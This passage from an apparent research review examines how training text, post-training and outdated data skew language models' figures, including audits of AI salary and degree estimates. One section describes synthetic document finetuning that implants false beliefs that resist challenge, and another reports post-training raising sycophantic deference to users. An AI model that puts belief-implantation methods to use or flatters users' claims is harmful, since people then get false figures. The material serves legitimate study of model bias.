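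Hansen and colleagues made a companion count of 18 diseases in RedPajama. Only 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term within the surrounding 100 words. Of those racial terms, 46% referred to Black people, who are 12% of the population, and 38% to White people. In the Pile, by contrast, White people were the group mentioned most often for 87 of 89 diseases. The two counts used different corpora, diseases and keyword lists, any of which could explain the disagreement. Reporting bias may be one reason for the high share of references to Black people, since writers often mention race only when the person is not White.

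Hansen and colleagues compared their counts with earlier results from GPT-4, which had written descriptions of typical patients with each disease. The comparison is indirect because GPT-4's training data is secret. GPT-4 described patients as Black even more often than would be expected from the text, particularly for hypertension, lupus and prostate cancer. But it also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the text underrepresents. The researchers call their results mixed on whether text frequency is the main influence on a model's output.

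### When the documents take sides

Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring slant. They took 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, and searched three open corpora for documents containing both of a claim's keywords. For each claim, they used GPT-4o to classify up to 100 documents in which the keywords were close together as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.

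The share of documents supporting a claim predicted models' answers better than the number supporting it. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, but they are only 31% of those that take a side. About 330 support magnet therapy for arthritis, which is 66% of those that take a side on it. The magnet claim and the claim that fluoridated water increases cancer risk had the highest shares of support across the corpora, and none of the three models with public corpora denied either claim. This pattern fits the slant account better than the volume account, but there are too few claims for a firm result.

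The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. Much of the misleading text was therefore the kind written about promoted topics.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of answers opposed the claim and 10% supported it. When they asked how the supposed effect works, 54% opposed it and 31% supported it. Questions about numbers often assume an effect in the same way. For example, asking how much weight people lose on a diet assumes that they lose some. The researchers did not test whether this wording inflates the figure, because they classified answers as supportive, neutral or opposed and did not ask for quantities.

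### Is it the frequency or the fame?

Famous things tend to be common in the world, well documented and often written about. A correlation between text frequency and accuracy could come from any of these. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is the best evidence that the training text itself affects accuracy, because it changed only the training documents.

Medical abbreviations provide another test, because some are common in hospitals but rare online. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues found only 12 documents in Dolma that explain or use it in that sense. Of the models they tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training corpus is not public, interpreted it correctly. Across 100 abbreviations, frequency in the notes and frequency in Dolma correlated at only 0.15.

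A study of newer models leaves more room for other explanations. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the symptoms of 2,000 real patients with rare diseases and grouped the results by how common each disease is, not by how often people write about it. Eight small open models ranked the correct disease first in about 40% of cases when it was among the less rare diseases, and in under 5% when it was extremely rare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, did so in 18.6% of the extremely rare cases, and in 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. When the researchers compared diseases with similar text frequency, the gap between rarer and more common ones hardly changed, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out text frequency as the cause.

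*Counting Clues*, by contrast, found that a simple counting method can match a language model at diagnosis. The method scores possible diagnoses using only how often each one appears near the patient's symptoms and other clues in an open corpus. The counts evidently hold much of the information needed for a diagnosis, but similar performance doesn't prove that the model uses them the same way.

Confounding factors are harder to separate for promoted topics than for diseases. Bitcoin, for example, is the largest and most famous cryptocurrency, and probably the most heavily promoted. Large companies also attract more coverage, which complicates tests of how well models recall revenue. To isolate the effect of promotion, researchers would need pairs of topics with similar fame and similar amounts of text, one written about mostly by sellers and the other mostly by independent observers.

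### Which way the errors lean

Most of these studies score answers as right or wrong, or compare rankings, and neither gives the signed error.

In many collections of real-world numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a similar skew in the digits of OLMo-Mix, a 22-terabyte open corpus. The study then gave six open models seven kinds of numerical task designed so that each digit would be correct equally often. The models produced small digits too often, in a pattern close to the one in the corpus, and their wrong answers showed the same bias.

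This skew could affect a salary audit even though it is unrelated to promotion. A model that produces 1 as the first digit too often may estimate a $90,000 salary at more than $100,000 and a $250,000 salary at less than $200,000. It could then overestimate pay for one group of jobs and underestimate it for another because their true salaries begin with different digits. An audit that compares AI jobs with other jobs should therefore match them on actual pay, or it may mistake this skew for an effect of promotion.

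## Evidence from experiments that alter the training data

Some researchers change the training text to test whether it causes a model's answers, which word counts alone cannot show. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents, but most others add invented ones. They train a model on the invented documents and compare its answers with the same model's answers before that training, or after training on different documents.

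None of these experiments appears to concern a promoted topic, and few concern numbers. Some use maths answers or birth dates, but only two of those described here gave a model a false figure for a real quantity. One falsified the temperature for baking a cake, and the other the number of charges for deliberately lit fires. Little research examines conflicts between training documents. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists only two notable studies of how models handle them.

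### When documents disagree

Krestnikov's maths experiments give the clearest evidence on how large a majority a false answer needs in the training data to become the more probable one. The models were trained from scratch, so everything they learned about a problem came from the experiment. When half of the solutions followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct and false answers nearly equal probability. When 60% followed it, the false answer was more probable in 72% of pairs, compared with 90% of pairs when 80% followed it, as described earlier. A false figure may therefore need only a modest majority to become the usual answer.

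Wrong answers that outnumber correct ones influence a model less if they differ from each other. In another test, each problem came with one correct solution and four that contained random errors, so only 20% were correct. A model with 86 million parameters still assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer, measured against every error that could have appeared. This effect disappeared when the varied errors followed a pattern. When half of the solutions were correct and the errors were random, larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, assigned 55 to 57% of the probability to the correct answer. That share was only 43 to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which of about ten errors appeared.

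For promoted topics, it may therefore matter whether the sellers agree. A single market forecast that hundreds of websites reprint resembles the consistent false rule. Returns that each seller makes up separately resemble random errors if some are too high and others too low. If nearly all are too high, the upward bias is itself a pattern that a model might learn. But this is an inference, because Krestnikov's measures don't distinguish wrong answers that are close to the truth from those that are far from it.

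The strength of the frequency effect also varies between models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained existing models on 4,000 sentences, 40 about each person, and varied how often each person appeared with a keyword. The models then had to choose between two people. All nine training runs shifted the choice towards the person who had appeared with the keyword more often, but the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama.

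### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A common figure can displace a rare one even if no document is false. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Text about North Korea mentions its leader so often that the word "singer" has too little influence on the answer.

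To measure this, the researchers trained models on artificial statements of two kinds, which shared some words but had different endings. "Happy New" might lead to "Year", for example, and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". The common kind outnumbered the rare kind by between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending to a rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending where it belonged. The resulting error rate followed a simple rule:

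relative error rate = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. Errors also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger. The largest model Zhang and colleagues list had 13 billion parameters, so the trend with size may not hold for the leading current systems. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) also treats the ratio as the main cause.

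Questions about an asset's return and its audited return have this form, because they differ by one word. If the sellers' figure is far more common, a model might give it even to users who asked for the audited one. The same could happen if someone asked for the average return on all coins, including those that failed, since most text on average returns may leave out the failures. Nobody seems to have tested overshadowing on returns or salaries.

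### Installing a false figure

Researchers can also add documents that all make the same false claim, much as sellers add their own text to the web. In synthetic document finetuning, which Anthropic's alignment research blog described in 2025, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers then continue training a finished model on them.

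*Believe It or Not* used the method to install 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. For each claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, 100 degrees too hot. A second model judged whether each of Llama's answers fitted the false claim or the truth.

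The researchers repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model usually began giving answers that matched the false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims required the most documents. The original corpus must have contained many cake recipes with the usual temperature, so a few thousand documents were enough to override a figure the model had already learned.

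The false claims also affected answers to questions that didn't mention them. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the retrained models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Answers to such indirect questions usually fitted the false claim, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Training on varied documents helped the claims spread to indirect questions, but on direct questions, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well. If the same applies to promoted topics, reprints of one press release could change a model's figure for a market's size but have less effect on related estimates.

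The models continued to assert most of the installed claims when questioned. Telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense lowered their agreement with the claims only slightly. Most answers also stayed the same after four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference either, and in one case a Qwen model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that challenges changed models' answers less when claims had been installed with 10,000 training documents than when they were supplied in the prompt. Asking a model whether it is sure may therefore do little to reveal that its salary estimate is inflated.

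In these experiments, half of the added text concerned one claim, and none of the invented documents was written to dispute it. The results show that a model can learn a false figure, but not how much promotion this would require in an ordinary corpus.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing numerical beliefs, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on Facebook posts that put the number of charges for deliberately lit fires at 183, when the true number was 24. A model that repeats the figure of 183 has a signed error of +663%.

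As training continued, the models mostly stopped repeating the false figure, 183, but their answers were still much too high. After 252 small training steps, 22 of 48 replies gave 183, but after 1,000 steps only 3 did. The researchers also checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true number. Over the same period, the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Searching a model's answers for the sellers' exact figures would miss this kind of effect, but measuring the signed error would reveal it.

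The posts did not cause all of the inflation. Models trained on neutral text gave 68 wrong results and often answered 133, although their training data did not include the posts. Models trained on corrected text gave 48 wrong results. None of the final models gave the true number.

### Whether the source matters

Sellers' text would do less harm if models learned less from unreliable sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this by training LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, each written in a different style. For 80% of the people, the model gave a higher probability to the birth date from newspaper-style text than to the one from novel-style text. When newspaper style was compared with social media style, the figure was 78%. The effect was weaker for other facts, such as a person's employer,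 and the averages over all five kinds of fact were 64% against novel style and 61% against social media style. When the test sentences were also written like a novel, the 80% fell to 57%, although the average hardly changed.

To see where such preferences come from, the researchers invented newspaper names and put them at the start of biographies. They then added biographies that agreed with one group of newspapers up to nine times as often as with the other. For people without added biographies, the model preferred the facts from the group that the added biographies had usually supported. The same method reversed the model's preference for the style of newspapers over that of novels.

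This kind of trust may not help with promoted topics, because it depends on agreement rather than accuracy. If sellers write most of the text about an asset, an auditor will usually disagree with the majority, and a model could learn to give the auditor less weight. A preference for newspaper style would also give more weight to press releases and sponsored articles.

A model can also learn from arbitrary labels which sources to discount. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers about them. They marked statements that fitted the answers with one random string of letters and statements that did not with another. When they then trained the model on new statements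 without any answers, it learned more from those marked with the string that had accompanied the fitting statements. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. On one test, however, the model learned even more from statements with a string it had never seen before, and the researchers could not explain why.

By contrast, *Believe It or Not* found that the apparent credibility of a source made no difference. Models adopted the false claims equally well whether the researchers' invented documents cited famous institutions, unknown ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests. These findings are compatible if models learn to discount a source when other documents contradict it, because the invented documents about each claim all agreed. Claims about future returns or market growth are hard to contradict when they first appear,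 so a model may have little chance to learn that their sources are unreliable.

Post-training appears to make models only a little less swayed by unreliable claims. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after post-training. They placed a claim about the answer in front of a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the odds of that answer. One claim came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Before post-training, this claim had about the same effect as a sentence that only mentioned the option. Post-training slightly reduced the claim's influence in every model family.

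In three of the five families, post-training did more to increase the influence of trusted speakers. After post-training, a claim from a professor or the user multiplied the odds of an answer by a factor roughly 7 to 55 times as large as the factor for a mere mention. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about training documents, because all these claims were in the prompt, with their speakers identified, and because sellers' pages seldom warn that the seller is usually wrong.

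### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have trained a model on the same topic while varying both the number of documents and their slant, and then measured the signed error in its estimates. Only varying both together can separate the effect of volume from that of slant. *Believe It or Not* varied the number of documents, and *Layer of Truth* (2025) varied the share of false statements from 10% to 100%, but neither reports how far the model's figures are from the truth.

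Researchers could invent an asset, so that it does not appear in the model's training data. They would first ask the model to estimate the asset's yearly return and adopt the answer, say 10%, as the true value, so any later error would come from the added training. They would write three sets of documents whose figures average 6%, 10% and 14%, which are slants of −40%, zero and +40%. They would train each copy of the model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents from one set, adding unrelated text so that every copy trained on the same amount of text. They would then ask each copy for the return fifty times.

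The simple averaging learner gives an idea of what to expect if slant is what matters. After n documents, its error is:

signed error = slant × n ÷ (w + n)

Here w is the number of documents that its starting estimate is worth. With an invented value of 1,000 for w, the errors would be:

| Documents read | Figures 40% too low | Accurate figures | Figures 40% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.6% | 0% | +3.6% |
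| 1,000 | −20.0% | 0% | +20.0% |
| 10,000 | −36.4% | 0% | +36.4% |

The volume account instead predicts that estimates will rise with the number of documents in all three columns, even where the documents' figures are accurate or too low. Researchers should also ask for a count, such as the number of shops that accept a coin, since this account is more plausible for counts.

Testing the missing-information account requires documents that are all true. Researchers could invent 1,000 coins and write an accurate report on each. They would train one copy of a model on reports about every coin, and another on the same amount of text about only the coins that gained value. If the account is correct, the second copy will be right about individual coins but will overestimate the average return. Adding reports on the losing coins should remove the error, while adding more reports on the winners should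 not.

To test the post-training account, researchers would have to add the documents before post-training. If post-training is the cause, it should raise the estimates in all nine conditions, including those with figures that are too low. *Believe It or Not* could not test this because its main experiments started from a finished assistant. More than one account could be right. If slant and post-training both matter, the finished assistant's errors would follow the pattern in the table, but every figure would be higher.

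A set of 40,000 documents for *Believe It or Not* cost about $80 to write, and the main design needs only 30,000 if the smaller sets are drawn from the larger ones. *Social Priors* (2026) provides a suitable type of question. It trains models on invented worlds and then asks them what share of a population has each of several motives, so the answers are figures. Imitating ordinary training would be harder, because documents that a model is trained on last may affect it more than the same documents scattered through a full corpus. Researchers could check this by repeating some of the conditions with a small model trained from scratch.

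## Audits against official records: AI jobs and AI degrees

An audit puts questions to finished models and compares the answers with official records. It can measure the signed error on a real promoted topic but, unlike a training experiment, can't show what caused the error. The most direct audit, by Trabelsi and colleagues, tested models' estimates of salaries for AI jobs and of the number of students who complete AI degrees. They published a first version in January 2026 and later replaced it with one that uses newer models and stricter matching. The later version covers 11 models, including several from 2026, with reasoning off or minimal.

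### Comparing similar jobs

To hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa, an American employer must first file an application with the Department of Labor, which publishes the job's title, occupation code, location and wage. Trabelsi and colleagues took approved applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each job title referred to AI work. They counted titles rated 70 or more as AI jobs and titles rated 30 or less as other jobs, and dropped the rest. An expert who saw only the titles agreed with this sorting for 190 of 200 titles.

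AI jobs may pay well because of their occupation, location or seniority, so comparing them with all other jobs would reveal little about the AI label. The researchers therefore grouped full-time jobs that shared a fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry and official wage level (a four-step scale of experience and responsibility). They then randomly drew equal numbers of AI and other jobs from each group that contained both. This gave 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 others in 655 groups, 495 of which held a single pair.

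They then calculated the signed error of every estimate and compared the averages:

AI gap = average signed error for AI jobs − average signed error for matched jobs

The subtraction removes any tendency to overestimate all salaries by the same percentage. Across the 11 models, the average error was +11.03% for AI jobs and +3.51% for the matched jobs, a gap of 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81). The gap was positive for every model.

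Two statistical artefacts are unlikely to explain the gap. Averaging percentage errors can make noise look like inflation, but a gap of 7.09% remains when the researchers use logarithms. Models' tendency to produce numbers with small first digits can distort comparisons between jobs with different pay, but the matched jobs had similar recorded wages.

In a second test, the researchers changed only the job title and kept the occupation code, city, industry and year the same. For each of the 495 single pairs, they asked each model about both jobs twice, once with the job's own title and once with the other job's title. The AI title raised the wage estimate by 10.17% on average, whereas the recorded wage of the AI job in a pair was only about 2.66% higher.

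The title must have caused the 10.17% increase, because nothing else in the prompt differed, but the word "AI" may not be the reason. For example, replacing "programmer analyst" with "senior machine learning engineer" also adds the word "senior". Such differences should partly cancel out over hundreds of pairs, since both jobs in a pair have the same wage level. It is harder to tell whether 2.66% fairly measures how much more AI jobs pay.

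### What the prevailing wage leaves out

Trabelsi and colleagues ask for the job's yearly salary but compare the answer with the prevailing wage, which is a legal minimum. An H-1B employer must pay the prevailing wage or what it pays its other staff with similar experience and qualifications, whichever is greater. A perfectly accurate salary estimate can therefore be higher than the prevailing wage but should not be lower.

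The minimum is also fairly low. According to the Department of Labor's proposed rule *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), the four wage levels are now at about the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay in an occupation and area. In fiscal year 2024, 63% of the certified applications for H-1B and two related visas were at the lowest two levels. For jobs at those levels, a model's answer would count as too high if it matched the occupation's median pay.

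A low minimum would inflate the errors for AI jobs and other jobs alike, and the subtraction would remove most of that. But the prevailing wage also has almost no way to reflect higher pay for AI work. Under the Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wage Determination Policy Guidance* (2009), which is still in use, officials first choose an occupation code by comparing the job's duties with standard descriptions, rather than relying on the title alone. They then choose one of four levels based on the experience, education and supervision required. Words such as "senior" or "lead" in a title can point to a higher level, but the guidance has no similar rule for "AI". The official wage survey provides one figure for that occupation, area and level.

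In an invented example, a machine learning engineer and a software developer work in the same city and have the same occupation code and level, so the prevailing wage for both is $120,000. Their employer pays the engineer $135,000 and the developer $125,000. A model that estimated both salaries correctly would still have signed errors of +12.5% and +4.2% against the prevailing wage. Its AI gap would be 8.3 points, slightly more than the one in the study.

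The strict matching makes this problem worse. By comparing only jobs with the same occupation code and wage level, the researchers removed the main ways a real AI premium could affect the prevailing wage, so the remaining 2.66% isn't an estimate of how much AI skills raise pay. It may come from differences between cities, because they matched jobs by state, or from private pay surveys, which H-1B employers may use instead of the official one.

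However, a real premium cannot explain every model's result, because all models estimated the same jobs and the gap was 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If AI jobs exceed their prevailing wages by 5 points more than other jobs do, DeepSeek's estimates are too high, and if the true figure is 19 points, every other model undervalues AI jobs. The audit therefore shows that some models misjudge the premium and that an AI title raises every model's estimates relative to the prevailing wage, but not that the typical model overestimates what AI jobs pay.

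The same government files could largely settle whether the gap reflects a real pay premium or inflated estimates, because they also contain the wage each employer offered. The researchers kept only applications that gave a single offered wage rather than a range, so they could recalculate every error against that wage. If the gap nearly disappeared, it would mostly have reflected a real premium. If it stayed near 7 points, the evidence for inflation would be much stronger. Some uncertainty would remain because pay figures for AI jobs on web pages may include bonuses and company shares.

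The official minimum may soon rise, because a proposed rule would increase all four wage levels. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that the rule had reached federal budget officials for review by November. An audit using records from after such an increase would find smaller overestimates even if the models' answers stayed the same.

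### Counting AI graduates

The second audit by Trabelsi and colleagues avoids this objection because the models had to estimate the same quantity that the official figure records. American colleges report each year how many students complete each programme. The researchers compared 304 of these yearly totals for AI programmes with 304 for related computing programmes, such as computer science and information security, from 2022 to 2024. They matched the two groups on year, degree type, college size, region, public or private status, and the previous year's number of graduates, grouped into bands.

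The prompt described the programme and the college without naming the college, and gave the previous year's number. The answers are therefore forecasts from supplied data more than numerical beliefs in the strict sense. The measure of error was:

error = log((1 + estimate) ÷ (1 + actual number))

The researchers had to add one to avoid dividing by zero, because the actual number was zero in 209 of the 608 cases. They compared the average error for AI programmes with that for matched programmes and converted the difference back into a percentage. The ratio of estimate to actual number was 28.47% higher for AI programmes, with a confidence interval from 12.80% to 46.32%. For example, if the typical ratio were 1.10 for other programmes, it would be about 1.41 for AI programmes.

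Very small programmes have a strong influence on this result. Predicting three graduates where there were none gives a ratio of 4, the same as predicting 203 where there were 50. An estimate for a programme with no graduates also cannot be too low, so any uncertainty pushes the average error upwards. This would favour a positive result if the AI programmes had no graduates more often than their matched programmes, which is plausible for a new subject.

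The effect shrinks to 14.57% among the 462 cases with a record from the previous year, and the confidence interval, from 0.28% to 30.89%, barely excludes zero. A rough calculation gives a difference of about 85% in the 146 cases without such a record. A college that opens an AI degree may wait years for its first graduates, while a computing programme without a record might be an old one that the college has reclassified, with students ready to finish. Models that did not account for this would overestimate AI programmes even if they were not biased in favour of AI.

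Other checks also point to a positive effect, but their estimates of its size vary widely. When the researchers compared AI programmes only with computer science, the difference was 38.94%. When they compared programmes within the same college, it was 32.56%, but only 116 cases remained and the interval ran from 0.22% to 75.34%. By year, the difference was 17.65% in 2022, 7.69% in 2023 and 54.49% in 2024, and only the 2024 figure was clearly above zero.

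The table gives both results for each model. "Open" means that the developer has released the model's weights.

| Model | Type | Salary gap (percentage points) | Degree difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 18.9 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | Open | 8.8 | 73.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 8.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 7.4 | 11.9 |
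| Qwen3-235B | Open | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | Open | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 4.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 4.6 | 13.1 |

All the figures are positive, but five of the 11 degree results are compatible with zero. The two columns are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, which is too low to mean much with 11 models. Grok has the third-largest salary gap but the second-smallest degree difference, while Llama is near the bottom on salaries and third on degrees. If a single bias in favour of AI caused both results, models with large salary gaps would probably have large degree differences too. Separate causes are at least as plausible, such as unusually high salary figures in the training text and a failure to account for how slowly new degrees produce graduates.

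### What changed from the January version

For the January version, Trabelsi and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,000 job titles, all from fiscal year 2024. The gap averaged 10.29 points in closed models and 4.24 in open ones. Among the closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, at 13.01 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast the smallest, at 4.87. The researchers suggested that post-training might be responsible, if raters reward answers that present AI as a safe and modern choice.

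That contrast does not appear in the later version. The average gap is about 7.0 points for the four closed models and 7.8 for the seven open ones (6.0 without DeepSeek). In the title swap, too, the closed and open models differed by only about one point. The later version uses different models and, unlike the January version, matches jobs on wage level, so it's unclear which change removed the contrast. Either way, the difference between closed and open models no longer supports the post-training explanation.

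The January version also reports how 17 models answered 100 questions that call for ranked lists, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" Closed models put AI in 88% of their lists and open models in 75%. When AI appeared, its average rank was 1.2 in the closed models' lists and 1.8 in the open models'. For investment questions, AI appeared less often, in 70% of the closed models' lists and 52% of the open models'. These results measure preference but not error, because recommendations have no official values to compare them with and AI may have deserved a place on some of the lists.

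In a third experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues compared how 12 open models internally represent "Artificial Intelligence" and 13 other fields with how they represent phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and "The most pathetic academic field". On average, AI was the closest field to the flattering, insulting and neutral phrases alike. The researchers conclude that AI is central among academic fields in these models, whether or not the models are biased in its favour.

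The full ranking suggests a simpler explanation, that the method may depend partly on the form of a field's name. The six fields with two-word names, such as earth science and civil engineering, all rank above the eight with one-word names, and physics comes last. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that models give AI special importance, and it is not direct evidence about their numerical estimates.

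### Training text or post-training?

The salary test cannot show whether an inflated estimate comes from the training text or from post-training, because all 11 models had already been post-trained and the researchers did not examine any training corpus.

The two may also be hard to separate in principle. During post-training, many developers train the assistant to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. They usually build the reward model from a language model, so it may carry over preferences from that model's training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. They recorded the score of every possible one-token answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

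Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The word probabilities of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way before any post-training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two families on identical human preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons between answers, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the difference. Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed clearly, though that group used a method that preserves more of the original model. If favourable views of AI persist in the same way, post-training could reinforce them even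 when the human raters don't share them. The experiments did not test views of AI or numerical estimates.

Post-training can also introduce a preference that barely appears in the training examples. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 product categories. The models usually answered "Nike" when asked to name a brand of running shoe, but "Brooks" when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they finally picked differed from the one they named.

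Parikh traced the change through three open models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. Given a choice between the two brands, the original models already gave the recommended brand 54 to 63% of the probability. Training on example answers barely changed this share. Training on preferences between answers then raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the preference data hardly mentioned the brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one of the models, OLMo 3, the preferred answer named the recommended brand only three times.

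Much of the preference data came from other language models that judged which answer was better, and Parikh suspects that the judges' preferences spread to the models in training. For one model, Tulu 3, the judge was GPT-4o, and preference training moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A judge that favours AI could conceivably raise an assistant's estimates of AI salaries in the same way, even if no salaries appeared in the preference data. But choosing a brand differs from estimating a quantity, and none of these experiments tested numerical estimates.

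The brand results also count against a simple version of the volume account. The models named market leaders, which probably have the most text about them, but mostly picked smaller brands. A large amount of text about a brand may lead a model to name it first without leading the model to recommend it.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also found that bias increased during post-training. The share of biased answers from OLMo 3 7B rose from 17.8% in the original model to 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Training on example answers had the largest effect in this test but little effect in Parikh's. Part of the first increase may come from the question format, which was different for the original model.

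The title swap could help show where the salary result comes from. Researchers could give OLMo 3 the same job details and titles after each stage of training and see when the AI title begins to raise the estimate. OLMo's training text is public, so they could also compare the result with the salaries quoted in it.

### When old text makes AI look small

Estimates about AI can also be too low, because a training corpus ends on a certain date and some quantities have grown since. If the text is accurate but out of date by t years, and the quantity grows by a fraction g each year, the expected error is:

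signed error (%) = 100 × (1 ÷ (1 + g)^t − 1)

If a model's training text is 18 months old, its estimate of a salary that rises 4% a year would be about 6% too low. The estimate would be 46% too low for a user count that grows 50% a year, and 65% too low for a quantity that doubles every year. Stale text therefore causes small errors for most salaries and large ones for counts of AI users, company revenues or the abilities of the best systems.

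Errors from outdated text and promotional text can cancel out. If sellers exaggerated the size of a market by 30%, and the market has since grown by 30%, a model that repeats their figure will be right by accident. An audit that finds no error therefore doesn't show that the text was accurate. The same figure would be too high when the text was new and too low a few years later if the market kept growing.

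The salary and degree audits give little information about the effect of stale training text. Their prompts covered particular past years, none later than fiscal year 2025, and the 2026 models were probably trained on text from most of that period. A general rise in pay would also affect both AI jobs and matched jobs, so it would mostly leave the gap between them unchanged. In the degree test, stale text should have lowered the estimates for AI programmes most in the latest year. The difference was in fact largest in 2024, but the yearly results are too imprecise to establish a trend.

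Researchers could separate errors caused by slanted text from those caused by outdated text by asking a model for the same quantity in a past year with plentiful records and in the current year. Slanted text should raise both estimates, while outdated text should lower only the current one. Reducing every AI figure by a fixed percentage might therefore improve the estimate for the past year but worsen the one for the current year.

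## Comparisons of companies with much and little news coverage

Publicly traded companies have to publish their revenue and profits, and stock exchanges record their share prices, so researchers can check a model's figures for thousands of companies. Some of these companies are in the news every day and others almost never. Most are not promoted topics, because much of the text about them comes from journalists and analysts rather than sellers. Comparing them therefore gives evidence about the effects of news volume and selective reporting, but only indirect evidence about promotion.

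### Forecasts for 4,978 Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, gave an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They asked both models for each company's share price and earnings per share on 31 December 2024, about six months after the models' training text ended, and told them not to use online data. The prompt did not include the current share price, so each forecast depended on what the model had learned about the company in training as well as on its prediction of later changes.

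ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.415 renminbi (RMB) higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.53% of the mean actual price of 19.28 RMB. They were also less accurate, with an average absolute error 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the signed error. All the price forecasts together averaged 20.76 RMB, so ChatGPT's must have averaged about 21.97 RMB and DeepSeek's about 19.55 RMB. ChatGPT's average was about 14% above the mean actual price, and DeepSeek's was about 1% above it. DeepSeek's forecasts for individual companies were still far off. Zhang (2026), who discussed *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a conference, calculates that DeepSeek's average error was about 8.83 RMB, over 40% of the average price, and questions whether such forecasts are reliable at all.

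Share prices rose during the forecast period. In slides about the study, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) give increases of 12.9% for the main Shanghai index and 17.6% for the Shenzhen one. ChatGPT's forecasts were therefore too high even in a strong market. If prices had stayed flat, both models' forecasts would have been further above them.

ChatGPT's earnings forecasts were 0.399 RMB per share higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 68% of average actual earnings. ChatGPT's average forecast works out to about double the actual average, and DeepSeek's to about 30% above it. The reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with these averages. It implies that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 RMB, although the two models' forecasts averaged only 0.97 RMB and actual earnings about 0.59 RMB. A few extreme answers might explain this, but the price results are easier to interpret.

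### How missing news sets the direction

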